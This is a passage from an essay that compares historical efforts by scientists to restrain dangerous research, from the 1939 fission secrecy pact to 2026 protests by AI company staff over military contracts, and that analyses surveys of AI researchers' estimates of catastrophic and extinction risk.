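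In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions. Much of the argument about AI risk is over the same disagreement.

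By mid-March, teams at Columbia and in Paris had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and the Paris team, led by Frédéric Joliot, had published. German troops had just marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and three fellow émigrés, Edward Teller, Victor Weisskopf and Eugene Wigner, then organised a pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

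The physicists nearly agreed to the pact. Fermi disliked it but agreed to follow the majority at Columbia, and leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised their support. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, also names Joliot as the one who refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. As far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting the pact, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, he risked losing credit and funding. A mistaken news release had also convinced his team that Americans had already published the same finding.

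In April Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart judges that the pact nearly succeeded. This is plausible for the neutron results, since only two groups were then doing that experiment, but other laboratories could have repeated the work within a year or two. Szilard was also a poor messenger, and the French would have found the plan more credible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. This fits Baum's advice to use messengers whom researchers already respect.

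Szilard's second attempt, in 1940, was more successful. He held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb. In June a journal printed a related discovery from Berkeley, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors proposing that his committee see papers on fission before publication. Within weeks American physicists were censoring all their fission research, without government involvement. *Physical Review* did not publish the withheld studies until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

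The danger was easier to see by then, because Germany was defeating France. Nearly all important American physics papers also went through one journal's office, and Breit promised to print the original date of each paper so that authors would keep their credit. Weart suggests that withholding one measurement might have changed the war. The measurement showed that carbon could be used in a reactor. German physicists wrongly ruled carbon out and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Later historians have disputed this explanation, because another German physicist found that purer carbon would work and the army still preferred heavy water.

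The secrecy did not stop the bomb. Szilard had joined Albert Einstein in urging the American government to support uranium research. He responded to the danger by restricting knowledge and helping his own side build first, much as some founders of AI companies did later.

### Joseph Rotblat and the Franck Report

In early 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb. He thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he heard late that year that Germany had given up its attempt, he asked to leave, and he departed on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience, though he also wanted to find his wife, whom he had last seen in Poland in 1939.

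The project employed more than 100,000 people, so the loss of one physicist made no visible difference. Rotblat had also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not persuade anyone. Almost everyone else kept working as before, even though the original reason for the project had disappeared. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that the colleagues he had talked to gave scientific curiosity as their most common reason for staying, because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives or feared for their careers.

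In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, tried to change how the bomb would be used rather than stop its development. They argued in a report that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy international trust and start an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries in an uninhabited place. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, about 70 scientists in Chicago signed Szilard's petition to President Truman, who probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

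The Franck group was right about the arms race but had almost no power left. The first test was five weeks away, and the government no longer needed their labour to use the weapon. If the same people had threatened to leave in 1942, they might have caused a serious delay, but they feared a German bomb then and wanted the project to succeed.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when a colleague objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA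 from animal viruses to bacterial DNA.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017. They replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to risk. A moderately risky experiment, for example, might have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American work, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

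No one is known to have broken the pause. Researchers had good reasons to comply, since it lasted only seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments that few laboratories could yet do. Several signatories were leaders of the field, and they gave up as much as they asked of others. Anyone who cheated would have struggled to publish the results. Biologists also hoped to head off stricter laws, which may have motivated them as much as fear of the experiments did.

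The later rules came under more strain when researchers were competing for a valuable prize. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before officials had certified it. The team later said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. It is unclear how much harm the pause prevented, because the techniques turned out to be much safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared. Asilomar shows that scientists can coordinate a short pause, but it provides little evidence about a long one that costs its participants a lot of money.

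### Refusing money for the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drafted a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. They believed the shield could not work reliably and would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. By 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's twenty leading physics departments.

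SDI officials said that they still had far more applications from universities than they could fund, and companies and government laboratories did most of the work anyway. A physicist who studied distant galaxies gave up nothing by signing the pledge. The United States never built the shield and scaled the programme back after the Cold War, but technical failures, disputes in Congress and the collapse of the Soviet Union are enough to explain this. The pledge probably helped sceptics in Congress by showing how many physicists doubted the idea, but there is little sign that it deprived SDI of people it needed.

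### The call not to create mirror life

Biologists have made a similar appeal about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems, and the viruses that infect bacteria, evolved to recognise ordinary molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and crops, and spread with little to stop it.

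Thirty-eight scientists working in nine countries argued in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it. As at Asilomar, people who could have gained from the research asked others to give it up.

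Scientists appear to be heeding the call not to create mirror life. Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported in 2026 that no research group was known to be working on mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. However, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international panel that is drafting recommendations for governments. One of the panel's four chairs heads a research institute in Shenzhen, which matters because China would have to take part in any lasting agreement.

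But nobody has yet had to forgo making a mirror organism, because nobody can make one. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to develop one in ten to thirty years. Scientists would also lose little by abstaining. Individual mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror proteins, told Science Focus that this makes the debate easier than the one over technologies that are both very useful and very dangerous.

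Scientists disagree about how early to stop. Some would ban work on a mirror ribosome, the structure that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins, while others see it as a useful tool that is still far from a cell. The biochemist David Perrin doubts the basic argument, because short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and several common antibiotics should still work. Kalra and colleagues warn that there are few reliable early signs that someone is building a mirror organism. Unlike Szilard, they reject secrecy as unworkable and destabilising. They want the United States to commit to abstaining even if it suspects that others are not.

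### Google staff and Project Maven

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen people resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it also dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud contract.

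Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, tries to explain why such action worked. He draws first on research into how experts influence policy. Experts tend to succeed when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach the people in charge, when they get involved before positions harden, and when they are more united than their opponents. In 2018 AI researchers had most of these advantages. They went to the same conferences, shared norms about responsibility, and were arguing about questions on which few managers had a settled view.

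The other part of his explanation is bargaining power, which depends on how much each side loses if they fail to agree. Skilled AI staff were scarce, and Google relied on the goodwill of ordinary users more than a company such as Palantir, which serves a few large clients. Belfield quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet". A small survey of British technology workers supports this, with 16% of those in AI saying they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

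Belfield also lists a clear success outside the companies. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of a Korean university because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms manufacturer. The university soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. Letters against contracts with American immigration agencies achieved less. Two months after Google gave way on Maven, its staff discovered that the company was secretly planning a censored search engine for China. Two of them called opposing one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

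Google also had little to lose. A senior manager had told staff that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed what Google did without stopping the military from using AI. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise not to develop AI for weapons.

In an appendix, Belfield treated the government, managers and employees as three players who must all agree before AI companies start working on weapons. This gives employees a veto, but only while the government cannot get what it wants from another company. He also warned that employees' influence might shrink if more people trained in AI, if the field grew less united or if the issue became more partisan. Google and OpenAI staff faced several of these difficulties eight years later.

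### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their systems in classified military work, HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on these two points, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

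Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 by 10 March. The Decoder reported that more than 100 AI staff at Google also sent similar demands to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. That is a lot of signatures for a letter that people signed within days, but the signatories were a small share of the companies' staff. If 800 of them worked at Google, they made up less than half a percent of its roughly 190,000 employees, whereas 3% to 4% of employees had signed the Maven letter. The comparison is crude, because a few hundred AI researchers may matter more than thousands of other staff.

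OpenAI's leaders seemed at first to agree with the letter, and Altman said the company shared Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes OpenAI's ideas for enforcing them, such as having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models, and running the models only in the cloud so they could not be built into weapons. But Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon. Hvylya, citing *The Atlantic*, reports that he announced a deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, although nearly 100 OpenAI employees backed the limits.

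The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which showed other companies that they could lose more than one contract by refusing. Employees of rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google was among them.

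According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on BBC interviews, Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This is close to what the letter asked for on weapons but weaker on surveillance, because the letter opposed mass surveillance with or without oversight. Enforcement is a bigger problem. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. Google says it reviews such contracts against its AI principles.

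In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner describes the campaign from the inside. He lobbied Dean, wrote a proposal for limits and oversight, and eventually messaged the chief executive. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and then the company quietly signed the contract. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left over the military contracts. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind and told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation if they spoke, which Google says its policies forbid. None of these departures led Google to reverse the contract.

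Belfield's analysis explains much of the difference from 2018. Eight companies were willing to sign, so staff at one or two of them had no veto. Their employers also had more to lose by refusing, since the government was now an important customer and had just punished a competitor. Negotiations were already well under way when the letter appeared. The protest may have influenced the wording of the contracts, but Altman had endorsed similar limits within a day of the letter, so it is hard to separate his staff's influence from Anthropic's.

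Both campaigns at Google were about military use, not catastrophic risk. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that Liguori left because of current contracts, not speculative fears about AI. Kirsch is a partial exception, because he also doubted that Google's governance was good enough to develop superintelligence safely. The campaigns are therefore better evidence of how much power AI staff have than of what they would do if they feared a catastrophe.

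### How AI compares

| Case | Rival actors | Cost of abstaining | Ease of detecting defection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission pact, 1939 | Two leading teams, others close behind | High: credit and funding | Hard until someone published | Joliot refused and the pact collapsed |
| Fission censorship, 1940 | Few in America; Germany outside it | Moderate: authors kept their credit | Easy: editors saw the papers | Secrecy held, but bomb work went on |
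| Rotblat, 1944 | Thousands of colleagues who stayed | High for him | Easy: he left openly | The project continued |
| Franck Report, 1945 | No country close to a bomb | High, in the government's view | Easy: bombing is public | The United States bombed Hiroshima |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A modest number of laboratories | Low: a few months | Fairly easy: results needed publishing | The pause held and rules replaced it |
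| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Many other applicants and companies | Low for most signatories | Fairly easy: universities record grants | The programme continued without a shield |
| Mirror life, 2024–26 | Perhaps none active | Low: few benefits | Hard: few early signs | Holding, but untested |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Several other contractors | Low: a small contract | Hard until the press reported it | Google left and the Pentagon continued |
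| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Eight companies that signed | High: contracts and government reprisals | Easy for contracts, hard for classified use | OpenAI and Google signed |

The number of people who took part does little to explain which efforts succeeded. Eleven scientists started the pause on recombinant DNA, while 6,500 academics signed the SDI pledge with little effect on the programme. Restraint lasted longest when scientists gave up little by it, or when a few editors or funders could enforce it. A group could also change what its own employer did, as at Google in 2018, without changing the wider project.

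Frontier AI shares the least favourable features of these cases. Several companies in more than one country compete to build it, and each would give up a great deal of money by stopping. Researchers cannot separate a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones as easily as chemists can separate mirror molecules from mirror bacteria. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a company can change a training method, or let AI systems do more of its research, without outsiders noticing. These features make the fission pact of 1939 a closer parallel than Asilomar.

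In some ways, a pause would be easier to arrange in AI. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they all depend on a small number of chip makers, who could help enforce limits as journal editors did in 1940. A narrow, temporary pause like the one in 1974 would also cost each company less than an open-ended one. But AI companies can profit without publishing, so they lack one of the main reasons biologists had to comply.

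Well-known successes are over-represented in lists like this one, because people who want a pause retell Asilomar and have little reason to recall a petition that everyone ignored. Suppose scientists made 100 attempts to stop a project and 10 succeeded. If historians wrote about 8 of the successes and 9 of the 90 failures, a reader would find 17 cases and conclude that nearly half of such attempts work. Quiet successes also go unrecorded, such as when an engineer talks a manager out of a project before it has a name. For both reasons, the share of successes in the table doesn't reliably show how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

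## What AI researchers believe about catastrophic risk

Joliot refused to join Szilard's pact partly because he thought an atomic bomb was many years away. A pact among AI researchers would also depend on how many of them see a danger. In one of the largest surveys, the typical researcher thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a disaster of this kind, as their greatest worry about AI. These results can both be true, although they appear to conflict, and both are less precise than they look.

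### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who wrote the essay on slowing AI down, also leads a series of surveys at AI Impacts, a research organisation. In October 2023 her team invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

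All respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Assuming that such machines would exist one day, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three versions of a more direct question. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. Another asked for the probability that this would result from human inability to control AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years.

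| Question in 2023 | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The median answer was 5% for the basic version of the question and 10% for the version about losing control, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The medians differ this much mostly because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer at least 10%. The share who did so was 47% for the basic version and 51% for the version about losing control. Different people answered each version, and chance could explain a gap that small.

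Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Seventy percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents were split on what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing slower progress and 39% choosing faster.

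AI researchers did not become more pessimistic as AI improved. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Zhang and colleagues used the same scale of outcomes in their 2019 survey and got a median of 2%.

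AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer figures, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since, so the 2023 figures are still the latest in the series.

### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They emailed 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and kept 4,260 completed responses. They didn't ask for probabilities, because they thought such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

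The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was about the same in universities and in industry.

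The 3.4% figure leaves out some people whose main worry was catastrophic risk. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, and humans losing their power to act in 1.0%. Because one answer could fall into several categories, the three together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have had a man-made plague in mind, but Karanam notes that few described a specific use. Even on a generous count, catastrophe was the main worry of only a small minority.

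O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come from how people use it. Some of their evidence supports this. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and one wrote that they were not at all worried about rogue superintelligence. But most respondents who named misuse did not give a view on extinction, because they were not asked for one.

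### How both results can be true

Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding elections with false information. If someone asks what worries her most, she may well say misinformation, because she expects it soon and can already see it happening. If a thousand researchers shared her views and gave that answer, AI Impacts would report a median extinction estimate of 5%, while the UCL team would report that 0% named existential risk as their top worry.

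AI Impacts got a similar ranking when it asked how much concern each of eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ranked the harms by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. Respondents were more concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, which 73% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

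A 5% chance of killing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, far more than false information is likely to cause, so the imaginary researcher arguably has her priorities wrong. But few people rank their worries by multiplying probabilities by deaths, and many who write "5%" on a form may not believe it firmly enough to act on it.

This combination suggests that advocates' usual talk addresses the wrong doubt. This researcher already accepts that AI could cause extinction, so more arguments that it could won't change what she does. AI Impacts also described to respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that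 working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

Of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, 55% also said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can hold this view and still give extinction a 5% chance, perhaps because they think the public worries about the wrong kinds of AI. Pointing to public alarm is therefore a poor way to persuade researchers.

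### The dispute over who answered

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply to its survey, so non-response bias could be very large. This is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Of those who replied, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. They made up about 9% of everyone contacted, so the share of everyone contacted who held this view could be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondents shared it, to 94%, if all of them did.

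Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate bias would still matter. If researchers who see at least a 5% chance of disaster were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 41% of all researchers, rather than the 58% found among respondents, and the median estimate would fall below 5%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, describes steps that should have limited the bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team offered people about $50 to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left in protest at the questions about extinction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who had studied in Asia at 84% of it. The Asian group gave higher probabilities of disaster, however, so underrepresenting them would have lowered the result.

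The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Their answers are sincere, but it is hard to see what knowledge they are based on, because these respondents had barely considered the subject.

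Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several critics of AI Impacts' survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because many were written from what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted answering because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply, and noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed out that AI Impacts receives funding from groups that promote concern about existential risk.

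Dietterich's refusal is an example of this bias, since a sceptic left the sample because of his views. AI Impacts accepts that this happens but thinks it is rare. In 2024 it invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who did said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show whether such refusals are rare.

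Dietterich also objected that some questions required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. This is a fair criticism of the question about long-run outcomes, but it doesn't explain the overall result, because the three direct questions didn't require that assumption, and more people gave an answer of at least 10% to each of them than to the long-run question.

The UCL survey is more exposed to non-response bias than the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The higher figure counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses in the final analysis are 4.3% of those invited. By comparison, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its own survey began answering, and 14% reached the last question. The UCL team also offered no payment. Nobody knows in which direction non-response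 biased the answers, since both sceptics and worried researchers may have wanted to be heard.

### How wording changes the estimates

AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and asked others how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The first group thought it would take 34 years to reach a 50% chance, while the second thought it would take 17. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance at every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

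Estimates of extinction risk can change greatly depending on how the question is asked. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, published in 2023, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

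Grace doubts that this ruins her results. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents gave much higher numbers. If careful thought exposed the mistake, one would also expect lower estimates from researchers who had thought a great deal about the subject, but theirs were similar or slightly higher. These replies are reasonable, but the obvious test would be to repeat Karger's experiment with AI researchers, which AI Impacts has not done.

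It is also unclear what kind of disaster respondents had in mind. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean a world where everyone is alive but has no say over the future. Grace acknowledges that extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, Karger's team asked only about extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

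Some surveys ask researchers whether they agree with a statement instead of asking for a probability. In 2022, 36% of the computational linguists in one survey agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can agree that a risk deserves concern without thinking it plausible this century, let alone giving it a 5% probability. The surveys show fairly reliably that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but the exact percentages should carry little weight.

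### Researchers inside and outside the companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits.

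Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would make other dangers worse, since faster AI research would also bring harmful abilities sooner. Seventeen feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would not keep up. Six worried that whoever automated research first could gain a lead nobody else could close.

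These figures don't describe AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited mainly through papers and workshops on related subjects, recommendations from other participants, and contacts in a training programme for alignment researchers. People who have published on self-improving AI are more likely than most to think it matters. One author also did most of the sorting of answers into themes alone, so another reader might have counted some of them differently.

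Researchers could worry about automated AI research without believing in a sudden explosion. Sixteen interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often that computing power might run short. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

The clearest division was between frontier companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research, and all reported regular discussions about it at work, often encouraged by their managers. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as teaching AI systems to recognise a promising idea. Several had given the subject little thought. One said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

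The two sides explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said they had watched the models improve and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Some company staff also acknowledged that researchers who are already convinced leave universities to join them, which would create a difference in opinion between the two groups even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

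Karanam's finding that academics and industry researchers named existential risk equally often does not contradict this. Her industry group covered all kinds of businesses, and people at frontier companies were probably a small part of it. The division makes an advocate's work harder, because academics, who have more to learn about automated AI research, have less influence than company researchers over whether it happens.

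### AI safety leaders

People who work on catastrophic risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers as a whole. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest equalled the median answer to most of AI Impacts' questions.

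This does not show that learning more about AI makes people five times as worried, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of working on it, and the organisers chose whom to invite. Several critics also complained that the guests came disproportionately from one school of thought. The wording probably explains part of the gap too, since the summit's question left out the word "severe". One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not even be bad.

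AI Impacts' data suggest that selection explains much of the difference. If study alone raised estimates from 5% to 25%, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should have given far higher estimates than their colleagues, but theirs were at most somewhat higher. The comparison isn't conclusive, because reading about a subject in one's spare time is different from working on it for years.

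### What researchers have said since

Both large surveys predate AI agents that do a substantial share of AI research, so researchers' views may have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's answers from April and May 2026. The experts' estimate of AI's impact by 2040 had risen from 7.86 the previous summer to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The scale measures the size of the impact, so a higher score does not mean a greater fear of catastrophe. Most of the experts still expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

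The panel's forecasts also show how quickly expert opinion can become outdated. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Company researchers have become more outspoken. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition on pacing AI development, warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports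 that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". People who speak out are not a random sample, but Nanda's estimate is not unusual: when AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment in 2023, more than 40% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

A newer survey suggests that more researchers now want to slow AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey preferred slower progress. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because AI Impacts asked about the pace of all AI progress, and a researcher could want to halt the most advanced systems while wanting the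 rest of the field to speed up.

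## Why researchers disagree about the risk

AI researchers who read the same papers and use the same models still disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for research behind today's AI systems, has put it below 1%. How much teaching could narrow this gap depends on why it exists. Researchers who doubt the danger may lack knowledge about it, may picture AI differently from people who fear it, or may have motives to disbelieve it.

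### What each explanation predicts about teaching

According to the knowledge-deficit model, people dismiss a risk mainly because they lack information about it. If that is correct, a good lecture should make researchers more worried, with the largest change among those who know least about the subject and hardly any among those who have already read the literature.

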